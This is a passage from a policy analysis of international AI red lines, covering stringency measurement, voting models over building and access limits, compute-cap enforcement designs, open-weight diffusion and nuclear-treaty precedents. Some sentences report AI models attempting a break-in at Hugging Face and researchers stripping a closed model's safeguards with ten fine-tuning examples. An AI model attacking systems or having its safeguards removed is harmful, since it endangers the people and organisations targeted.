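Economists have long tried to measure the strictness of environmental rules, partly to learn whether strict rules discourage investment or shift trade. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that more data would not be enough because four of the obstacles are conceptual: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. They find that few existing approaches come close to an ideal single measure.

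All four have counterparts in AI. Multidimensionality is the problem of the two packages above. Simultaneity arises because rules and pollution affect each other. A badly polluted country may adopt strict laws and still look lax if judged by its air quality. Similarly, a country that suffers many AI-enabled cyberattacks may have strict rules because of them. Industrial composition matters because a rule costs little where the industry is absent. Barbados could copy a Californian cap on training runs without constraining any developer. Capital vintage is the age of equipment, which affects how cheaply firms can comply. A rule about tracking devices in new chips might do little about data centres full of older chips.

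Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini (2020), in *Measuring environmental policy stringency*, computed 13 indicators for 19 OECD countries from 1995 to 2009 to test how much the choice of measure matters. Denmark came first on the OECD's composite index, Spain on a count of policy instruments, Austria on spending to reduce pollution, and Sweden on carbon dioxide emissions relative to its mix of industries. Germany and Belgium kept fairly stable positions, but Canada and Greece moved a lot. Galeotti and colleagues concluded that the rankings were not robust.

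The composite index contains a choice of weights that is easy to miss. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (Botta and Koźluk, 2014) scored 15 policy instruments from 0 to 6 and combined them into six groups. It then averaged a score for market-based policies, such as taxes, with a score for the rest, such as emission limits, which gave each half equal weight. In the comparison by Galeotti and colleagues, which rescales every indicator to 0–10, Spain averages 5.2 on market-based policies and 2.5 on the others, against 3.1 and 4.8 for the Netherlands. Neither country is plainly stricter, because the composite puts the Netherlands ahead but a large enough weight on market-based policies would put Spain ahead.

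Botta and Koźluk admit that the index simplifies a multidimensional reality, and defend it partly by arguing that it correlates fairly well with other measures. In the later comparison, it correlated fairly well only with similar measures, and its correlation with the carbon dioxide indicator was 0.28. The index may still be useful for tracking one country over time, since at least its weights stay the same.

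Scrieciu (2015), in *Measuring Environmental Action and Economic Performance in Developing Countries*, found no agreed definition of environmental strictness. Some researchers mean the cost of compliance, others the number and coverage of the rules, and others how firmly officials enforce them. The imaginary cap in Barbados is not strict at all by the first definition, as strict as California's by the second, and impossible to judge by the third until somebody breaks it.

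Some quantities have a true value that nobody can observe well, such as the amount of pollution a law has prevented. Simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage mostly create this kind of measurement problem for strictness. Multidimensionality makes the overall comparison ill-posed, because even perfect information about every rule in Spain and the Netherlands would not show which country is stricter until someone decided how much weight to give each kind of rule. *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency* (2013), an earlier working paper by Brunel and Levinson, proposes a measure that researchers could construct separately for each pollutant. The equivalent for AI would be to report building limits and access limits separately, without combining them into a total.

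### Seven states vote on two issues

A small voting example shows how wider participation could change the rules. Two developer states, both at (0.2, 0.75), have been making the rules alone. Five non-developing states, all at (0.8, 0.2), then join them, and the seven vote by simple majority, first on building limits and then on access limits.

Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948 is the standard result on majority voting over a single issue, and Miller sets it out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014). It applies when each voter has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they lie from it in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, the middle (median) voter's favourite then beats every alternative.

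Two of the seven favourites for building limits are 0.2 and five are 0.8, so the median is 0.8. The median for access limits is 0.2. The outcome therefore moves from (0.2, 0.75) to (0.8, 0.2), which is tighter on building and looser on access, as the divergence hypothesis predicts.

The outcome also shifts abruptly. With two newcomers, the sides have equal votes, and no majority would vote to leave any point between the two favourites. The third newcomer shifts the result of both votes all the way from one favourite to the other, and the fourth and fifth change nothing. Real positions would be less tightly bunched, so the outcome would probably move in smaller steps.

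### When whole packages go to a vote

Diplomats often trade concessions on one issue for gains on another, so the seven states might vote on packages that cover both. Voting on packages makes no difference in this example, because five of the seven states have the same favourite package and can outvote the other two.

A problem arises when the newcomers differ. Suppose only three of them are at (0.8, 0.2), and the other two resemble the state in the earlier model that fears armed groups and hackers, which preferred (0.8, 0.8). No group then has a majority, but any two together do. The table gives each group's extra loss from three packages compared with its favourite. This loss is *D*(*d* − *d\**)² + *A*(*a* − *a\**)², where lower is better and the invented values are the same as before.

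| Package (*d*, *a*) | Two developer states | Three states that want access | Two states that fear armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.75) | 3.60 | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 1.85 | 0.76 | 1.84 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 3.85 | 0.36 | 1.44 |

From (0.8, 0.75), the developer states and the states that want access both gain by moving to (0.6, 0.5), so that package wins by five votes to two. The states that want access then join those that fear armed groups to raise the building limit, and (0.8, 0.5) wins, also by five to two. Next, the developer states and the states that fear armed groups raise the access limit again, by four to three. This returns the rules to (0.8, 0.75), and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

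Every group has stayed consistent, yet the majority has loosened both limits at once and then tightened them again one at a time. Asking how strict "the majority" wants to be therefore makes little sense.

Such cycles are normal. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that, when voters prefer packages nearer their favourite and no package beats all others, a chain of majority votes can lead from any package to any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. A chair who knew every state's preferences, and could count on states to vote according to them, could therefore arrange a series of votes that ended at almost any package, even one that every state liked less than some alternative.

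A stable winner exists only in special arrangements, such as when one voter sits in the middle and the others pair off on exactly opposite sides. Miller still thinks people exaggerate the chaos. When positions are roughly balanced around a centre, each vote can move the outcome only a little further out, so a chair would need many strange-looking steps to reach an extreme. This is less reassuring for a negotiation among a few blocs, because in the example with three groups, if preference is measured by simple distance, one vote could move the outcome up to 0.36 further from the centre on scales that run only from 0 to 1.

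Voting on each limit separately restores a stable result. Kenneth Shepsle described this in 1979 as a structure-induced equilibrium, because the procedure creates stability that the preferences alone don't. Across the three groups, five of the seven states want a building limit of 0.8, so 0.8 wins. For the access limit, three states want 0.2, two want 0.75 and two want 0.8, so the median, 0.75, wins. The outcome is (0.8, 0.75), and no proposal to change just one of the limits can defeat it.

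These rules are tighter on building than the developer states' original (0.2, 0.75) and the same on access, so we can call them stricter without weighting one against the other. This outcome required only that two of the five newcomers fear the spread of AI more than they value access to it.

The stability lasts only while the procedure forbids linked proposals, since (0.6, 0.5) would still win if someone could put it to a vote. It also depends on how the negotiators divide the subject. Feld and Grofman studied what happens when the choice of issues is open to dispute. Suppose the seven states voted first on overall strictness, *d* + *a*, and then on the balance between the two limits, *d* − *a*, and each preferred whatever lay nearer its favourite. The middle positions would be 1.0 and 0, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The same seven governments would therefore end up with looser limits on both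 building and access if they treated strictness as one quantity than if they voted on the two limits separately.

At a real conference, chip tracking could go on the agenda either as a way to verify compute caps or as a control on buyers, so whoever drafted the agenda would have some power over the result.

### Whether more members weaken a treaty

All of this assumes that states comply when they lose a vote, but they can refuse to sign the treaty. If every change needed the consent of all seven states, the two developer states would keep (0.2, 0.75), their favourite. Wider participation could then matter only if the developer states needed something from the others, or if without a treaty they would end up with an outcome they disliked, such as a race with hardly any building limits.

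Many scholars of international relations expect a treaty to get weaker as it gains members, because reluctant states will sign only if it requires less. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces this expectation to an assumption that every member must adopt the same policy. Using a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, he ranks eleven states from the most to the least willing to cut pollution. If all of them join and vote on one common level, the result is what the sixth state wants. If only the five most willing join, the result is the larger cut that the third state wants.

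Gilligan instead lets each member have its own limit. One state proposes a treaty, and the others accept it or keep bargaining. In his numerical example, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit two. A treaty among all five cuts the total from 6 to 2.18, with the fifth state emitting 1.34, the proposer 0.51 and the rest 0.11 each. If the four cleaner states exclude the fifth, it still emits two units, three of the four make smaller cuts, and the total is 3.47. Most of the others cut more when the reluctant state is included because they get something in exchange.

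If a treaty requires the same level of strictness from every member, the trade-off returns, and in some cases no treaty can include everyone. A common rule may also require members to change their policies in opposite directions. Gilligan notes that when the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated.

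His result depends on two other assumptions that matter here. The first is that the treaty needs the agreement of every invited state, so no state can stay out while the others clean up, even though the fifth state would be better off outside. The second is that every state wants all the others to pollute as little as possible.

That last assumption fits limits on building AI reasonably well, at least among governments that fear frontier risks, because each would like the others to hold back. It fits access limits badly. Kenya might want the United States to allow more chip exports, while a neighbour worried about armed groups wanted it to allow fewer, so they would disagree about whether loosening or tightening controls counted as cooperation. If export controls are the harm an agreement is meant to reduce, as tariffs are in a trade treaty, then a deeper agreement on access would mean looser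 controls.

Some limits are also easier to vary between members than others. Countries could have different chip quotas or ceilings on training compute, though high ceilings might attract developers from elsewhere. A ban on systems that copy themselves without approval would work poorly with exceptions, since one such system could affect everybody. The old worry that large treaties have weaker terms therefore still partly applies to banned capabilities, because a state that wanted such systems could insist on a weaker ban for all.

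Studies of actual treaties give no simple rule for how the number of members affects depth. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the dilemma is too simple because depth itself has several dimensions. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups reach shallower trade agreements the first time, when their preferences differ most, but not in follow-up agreements. If AI treaties followed that pattern, a broad first agreement might be weak without making later ones weak.

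### Ranking packages by the risk that remains

The best defence of a single number is that supporters of red lines want strict rules because they fear a catastrophe, so one could rank packages by the expected catastrophic risk that remains under each. A compute cap and a chip licence would then share a unit, and nobody would have to choose *w* arbitrarily.

The illustrative model already contains a measure of this kind. Two of its terms, *D*(1 − *d*)² + *A*(1 − *a*)², represent the remaining risk from frontier development and from the spread of AI. Both states use *D* = 10 and *A* = 4, which leaves a risk of 6.65 under the developers' package and 2.96 under the newcomers' package. The developer's home state would therefore have to agree that the newcomers' package is much safer. It would reject the package only because it would lose so much from slower frontier work.

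This improves on the index because governments can agree on the ranking while wanting different rules. But they agree here only because the example gives them the same beliefs about danger. The remaining risks are equal when 0.64*D* + 0.0625*A* = 0.04*D* + 0.64*A*, which means *A* is about 1.04 times *D*. A government that considers the spread of AI even slightly more dangerous than that will reverse the ranking of the two packages.

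Two states from the earlier table do so. The one that fears armed groups and hackers has *A* = 16, so by its estimate the developers' package leaves a risk of 7.40 and the newcomers' package leaves 10.64. The government that thinks little of frontier risk has *D* = 2, and it puts the two risks at 1.53 and 2.64. Both would say that replacing the developers' package with the newcomers' had made the world more dangerous.

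So a common scale exists, but people who disagree about which route leads to catastrophe will place the packages on it differently. That disagreement is at least about facts, so better evidence could in principle narrow it. It is hard to measure how much a downloadable model would help an armed group, compared with how likely a frontier developer is to lose control of its systems, but the question is well defined. Narrowing the disagreement might take a long time, because catastrophes are rare and each government has a commercial or military reason to prefer one answer.

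Remaining risk also differs somewhat from what people mean by strictness. A ban on harmless chatbots would be strict but prevent no catastrophe, while better locks on a developer's data centre could prevent one without forbidding anything. Some restrictions may even increase risk. If export controls led a rival to build its own chips and race harder, a higher *a* would leave the world less safe, a possibility the model's assumptions exclude. Showing that wider participation made the rules safer wouldn't show that it made them stricter, though safety is probably the more important question.

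### When one number does no harm

A single score is harmless when one treaty is tighter than another on both building and access. The tighter treaty scores higher at every weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the choice of *w* affects only the size of the gap.

The same is true if states' preferences on the two limits rise and fall together. Suppose governments differed only in how much they feared AI, and one wanted (0.2, 0.3), another (0.5, 0.4) and a third (0.8, 0.9). The state in the middle on building limits would also be in the middle on access limits, so separate votes would always choose that state's package. New members could move the outcome only up or down the same list, so "stricter" and "looser" would have their ordinary meaning.

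A shared order alone doesn't guarantee that votes on whole packages will be stable. The favourite packages would also have to lie on a straight line, or come close to another of the special arrangements.

Whether a single number can measure strictness therefore depends partly on what governments want. If states without a frontier developer wanted tighter limits on both building AI and access to it, because they feared AI more than the United States or China did, a single number could describe their influence well enough. The more accurate the divergence hypothesis is, the less informative a single number would be.

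## Whether building limits can be enforced without access limits

The illustrative model treats building limits and access limits as independent, so a treaty could set the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. In practice, enforcing building limits probably depends on access limits. A cap on training restrains developers in California and Beijing only if nobody can gather enough chips elsewhere. If chips move freely, a company that dislikes the cap can train its model in a country that ignores it. States that asked for both strict building limits and easy access would then have made the building limits ineffective.

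### The steps in enforcing a cap

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes what enforcement would take. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Under the regime he describes, governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. They would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and use hardware checks to make sure nobody runs prohibited training there. They would track the production of new chips to ensure that they go only to monitored sites. They would also restrict research that would make large runs unnecessary or let a developer spread one run across many small sites. Each government would enforce these rules domestically and let its rivals verify that it was doing so.

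Under a limit on building, people could keep using existing models. But if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, including one that could help build others faster, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models too. That is much harder than monitoring training, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

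These steps affect different states. The cap mostly restrains the United States and China. Consolidation and monitoring apply wherever there are chips, including at a university in Nairobi or a bank in Frankfurt, and Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Research limits have to apply everywhere because researchers could move to a country without them. Production tracking applies to a few states with unusual bargaining power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places the key chip suppliers in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most of these host no frontier developer, but the regime would fail without their cooperation.

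Barnett wants governments to keep the option of the cap open, without adopting it now, by tracking existing chips, fighting smuggling and controlling exports of chip-making equipment. This order is unattractive to a state without a frontier developer, because it would accept access limits today in return for building limits that the United States and China might never adopt. Such a state could reasonably insist that both begin on the same day.

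### A lower cap needs more policing

Barnett takes his regime from a draft treaty that he wrote with colleagues at his institute, so the two works do not support it independently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². It measures clusters in H100s, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

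At the same rate, 1,000 of these chips would reach 10²⁴ in about 12 days. A run of 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take 10,000 chips almost four months. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

A cap at 10²⁶ might need little control over who owns chips, because a violator would need a site that is hard to hide, but a cap at 10²⁴ needs control over much smaller clusters. This is a problem for the divergence hypothesis, since the more a state tightens the building limit, the more it has to rely on access limits to enforce it.

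Progress in algorithms also makes enforcement harder. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ in about four years, and at the fast rate in just over a year. If the research restrictions failed, the treaty's members would have to keep lowering both the cap and the size of cluster exempt from inspection.

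A cap this low would also restrain some states that host no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide whether a state hosts one, which is a hundred times the treaty's cap of 10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that cap. A French or Canadian company well behind the frontier could still have to stop.

### Controlling possession or controlling use

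Proposals of this kind go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Later designs differ on whether to restrict a country's possession of chips or only its use of them.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues controls how members use AI chips and whether outsiders can have them. By default, it allows chip sales between members and denies sales to outsiders. Members have 120 days to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored site. Private owners keep their chips, although some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Outsiders could still rent chips in a member's monitored data centre, unless the members decided to stop that too.

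Any state can join the treaty, and the members of its executive council pay the regular budget. But the council starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto, and inspectors from both must be present to approve any training run above 10²² FLOP. A Kenyan laboratory would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a Swahili model for ten days on 16 chips. The treaty also allows for hardware that would let the council switch chips off remotely.

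Belfield proposes four institutions: national regulation of the largest training runs, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an NPT-like agreement on chips, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. The agency would set safety standards, check compliance and promote access to AI's benefits, but it would not cap training. Members of the chip agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. The aim is to prevent "compute havens" that would attract unsafe training.

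This design restricts possession, though only of a small class of chips. Kenya and Germany would face the same formal test, but Kenya might fail it because it lacks trained inspectors, even if it had no wish to shelter a reckless developer. Belfield concedes that critics could see the agreement as dividing countries unfairly, as they do the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as importers that might resent it. He also thinks the agency would more likely begin with US allies and without China. In that case, importers everywhere would accept conditions on chips while China, one of the two main countries developing AI, stayed outside the rules on building it.

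*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) suggests a lighter regime built into the chips. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District and writes mainly about access for the Global South. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered copies, and lose some functions if they didn't check in periodically. Anyone could own the chips, and restricting them would require several parties to agree. Bodies such as the African Union would verify compliance in their own regions. These rules would produce the records inspectors need to enforce a limit on training, but would not set a limit themselves.

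| Design | Limit on building | Possession of chips | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval above 10²² | Allowed for members under monitoring, refused to others | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Belfield | Safety checks on the largest runs, no cap | Large purchases only for certified states | An international agency, probably begun by US allies |
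| Gomes | None at first, only records of large runs | Open to all | Several parties jointly, with regional bodies |

### Monitored access as a compromise

Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. The chips would stay in a few large data centres, where inspectors could monitor them and customers anywhere could use them. A Kenyan ministry that can't afford chips would lose little. The Emirates, which want to host data centres, would do better under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which lets members keep monitored chips at home.

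Renting leaves the customer dependent on the supplier's government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises states without a frontier developer to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own machines where they can, and keep open-weight models in reserve. The paper came after a US directive of June 2026 led a developer to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. A promise from the company would not have prevented that, so a useful guarantee would have to bind the government too.

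The treaty's exemption for small clusters offers some independence. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes. A ministry could therefore run one of these models on its own machines without a monitor. But the margin is thin. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, would not fit, because it would need 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight.

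The exemption would have to end if a catastrophically dangerous model were released, because inspectors would then need to reach every cluster able to run it. Building limits require some control over chips, but they also make loose access safer, since a model that was never trained can't be misused. This gives states that want easy access another reason to want strict building limits, and it may be a better argument to put to Washington than fairness.

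### How capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a lead in AI tends to last even as the leaders' capabilities spread to others. Better hardware and algorithms make training cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. More developers can then afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but a given budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders move ahead too. Those spenders will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, so regulating them deals with the worst risks until others can afford the same capabilities.

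A cap on training would hold back the leading developers while others caught up, so governments would have less warning of what smaller developers were about to achieve. Because the cap would limit the number of operations used in training, better algorithms would keep raising the capability of the models that developers could legally train.

Publishing weights spreads capability faster than falling costs do, because the recipient doesn't have to train anything. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript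 engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. The network had no active defenders and was built with a route to the target, so a real company would be harder to attack.

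Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, so the gap between what an attacker could do with them and with Kimi K3 may be smaller than the gap in their scores. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

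Other measurements put the lag at between three and ten months. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models it had tested were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. On general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The tests and models differ, so the results can't be combined into a trend, but all of them give defenders less than a year.

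Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights or chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a US official's unproven allegation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation would fit the test results, perhaps because a model that refuses to write attacks gives imitators few examples to learn from. If distillation works well, a supplier that offers foreigners online access to its models also gives away some capability, however closely it guards its data centre.

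These releases are weaker evidence for the enforcement objection than they first appear. The developers are in China and the United States, and a cap that held in both countries would stop them from training better models to publish. The cap can't remove weights already in circulation, which anyone can train further. Scher and colleagues' treaty therefore also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations. But 16 H100s could do that much in about ten weeks, and a cluster that small doesn't have to be declared. The same chips would need two years to break the main cap, so the limit on further training is a much larger gap in the treaty.

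### Leakage in the illustrative model

The model can include this dependence through a leakage rate *k*, the share of a building limit that fails if there are no access limits at all. The effective building limit is then

*d*(1 − *k*(1 − *a*))

The building limit works whatever happens to chips and models if *k* is 0, but only as far as the access limits do if *k* is 1. The table applies the formula to the newcomers' package, (0.8, 0.2), and the developers' package, (0.2, 0.75), and gives the risk that remains under each, again with *D* = 10 and *A* = 4. The last column shows the package that the state without a developer would now choose if the limits as written still impose the same costs on it.

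| Leakage *k* | Effective building limit, newcomers' package | Effective building limit, developers' package | Remaining risk, newcomers' | Remaining risk, developers' | New preferred package (*d*, *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.96 | 6.65 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.175 | 5.26 | 7.06 | (0.97, 0.52) |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 9.62 | 7.48 | (0.94, 0.79) |

At half leakage, the newcomers' package still limits building much more than the developers' package does. At full leakage, it loses nearly all of that advantage, and because it also lets AI spread more freely, it leaves the world more dangerous than the developers' package does. The two packages leave equal risk when *k* is about 0.76.

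The last column counts more heavily against the divergence hypothesis. A state without a developer that believed leakage was high would itself ask for strict access limits, and at *k* = 1 it would want slightly stricter ones than the developer's home state wanted with no leakage. The home state would also want stricter limits than before, rising to 0.94 at half leakage and the maximum at full leakage. It would therefore still want stricter limits than the state without a developer, as the hypothesis predicts, but the latter would no longer be asking for loose access.

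Nobody has measured *k*, and it depends on the cap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, which suggests that little frontier training could move elsewhere today. Leakage would be higher with a cap at 10²⁴, which far more sites could break. Monitoring could reduce leakage without denying anyone chips. If it cut *k* from 1 to 0.25, the newcomers' package would have an effective building limit of 0.64 rather than 0.16. Much of the case for combining strict building limits with loose access therefore depends on whether inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. Barnett says monitoring hardware must advance beyond prototypes before it could withstand a determined state.

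### Whether restricting access reduces safety

Gomes disputes the formula's assumption that tighter access limits always reduce leakage. He argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and suppliers beyond the regulator's reach. Regulators then see less of what is going on, and the risk may not fall by much. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real dangers, especially where a model has extreme capabilities, but thinks this shift may cancel the gain.

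His best evidence is a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before US authorities shut it down. That sum would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at the prices Scher and colleagues give, enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. So displacement happens, and it could be serious if the cap is low. But the case doesn't show that the controls made things worse. Without them, the same buyers could have bought more chips openly, which would have helped regulators only if the legal sales were monitored.

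Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is weak evidence of how a ministry would respond if a foreign government cut off its access to AI, because it concerns employees breaking company rules.

His argument works better for chips and cloud services than for the open weights in his title. Regulators lose sight of a customer who leaves a monitored data centre for smuggled chips. But they could never see someone running a downloaded model on a private machine, so they would lose little visibility by banning the publication of new weights. AISI points out that after a release the developer can no longer monitor users or improve safeguards.

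Gomes replies that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed the safeguards from one through its developer's retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Still, the developer of a closed model can monitor that service and shut it down. Gomes would rather put the controls in the hardware, but he reports that people now run compressed models on consumer machines and that older chips without the controls will stay in use for years. Under his rules, a large new training run would be much easier to detect than misuse of a small model that is already public.

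His argument about safety in the countries that lose access is more persuasive. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, provided they can use the best closed models. A country without that access gets no head start, and then faces attackers who have downloaded open models of similar ability. Open models can also help defenders. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to fend off an attempted break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026. A treaty that restricted published weights could make up for some of this loss by giving every member's cyber defenders early access to the closed models, which would not require shipping any chips.

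## Evidence from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties

In the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make them, and asked in return for help with reactors and for disarmament by the states that had them. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons also combine prohibitions with promises of trade. States have argued over these terms for decades, leaving a long record of what they want when a few others hold a dangerous technology that many could put to civilian use.

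Arms control specialists distinguish vertical proliferation, in which states that already have a weapon get more or better ones, from horizontal proliferation, in which other states or groups get it for the first time. Limits on vertical proliferation resemble development-side red lines for AI because they restrain the few states that are furthest ahead, while limits on horizontal proliferation resemble diffusion-side red lines.

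Nuclear treaties are an imperfect match for AI red lines. A state that promises not to make a bomb limits what it may build, although the purpose is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. States that complain about nuclear access want reactors, fuel, medical isotopes and the equipment to produce them, and rarely ask for weapons. With AI, however, a government may want to buy the same model it fears.

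### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* lists China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States as the five that had. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Article I of the NPT, reprinted in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), bars the five nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping other states to make them. Article II bars the other members from making or acquiring them, and Article III requires those members to let the IAEA check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Article IV, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, recognises a right to use nuclear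 energy peacefully and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

The NPT's drafting history comes close to showing what rules the leading powers would write alone, a baseline that is missing for AI. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, with no article on disarmament, to a disarmament committee in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons objected, and Mexico proposed its own wording. The final text included Article VI, on disarmament, and a broader Article IV, which covered equipment and materials as well as information.

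Wider participation therefore moved the treaty in both directions the divergence hypothesis predicts. It moved the limit on the nuclear powers only a little, because Article VI requires only negotiation and sets no deadline. The world's stockpile rose from just under 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, but mostly because of the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow.

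The non-nuclear states gave up much of their leverage in 1995, when the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely beyond its original 25-year term. In return, the nuclear powers agreed, among other things, to complete a test-ban treaty by 1996. They met that deadline, but the treaty has never entered into force because several of the states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The limits on new possessors therefore became permanent before the promised limit on existing ones took effect. Barnett's proposal to start with chip controls would expose AI importers to a similar risk.

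A test ban is probably the closest nuclear equivalent of a cap on training runs, since it makes better weapons harder to develop but doesn't restrict existing ones. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954. But in 1996 India was one of three states that voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the UN General Assembly. It objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, and two years later it carried out five nuclear tests. This fits the earlier suggestion that India might support a compute cap until an Indian company approached the limit.

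### A ban that its targets did not join

By 2016 many non-nuclear states had lost patience with Article VI. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led a campaign for a complete ban, and that December the General Assembly voted to open negotiations. More than 120 states took part. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and so did nearly all the allies that rely on American weapons for protection.

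On 7 July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against, and Singapore abstained. Members of the treaty may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host another country's. The preamble protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

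This is the closest precedent for the divergence hypothesis. States without the weapon negotiated almost entirely among themselves, and they chose the strictest possible limit on the states that had it while protecting their own civilian access to the technology.

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty also shows how little a majority can achieve alone. In the earlier voting example, the newcomers could outvote the developer states and impose a building limit on them. States without nuclear weapons won the 2017 vote overwhelmingly, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable even among states outside it. That may happen, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has disarmed so far.

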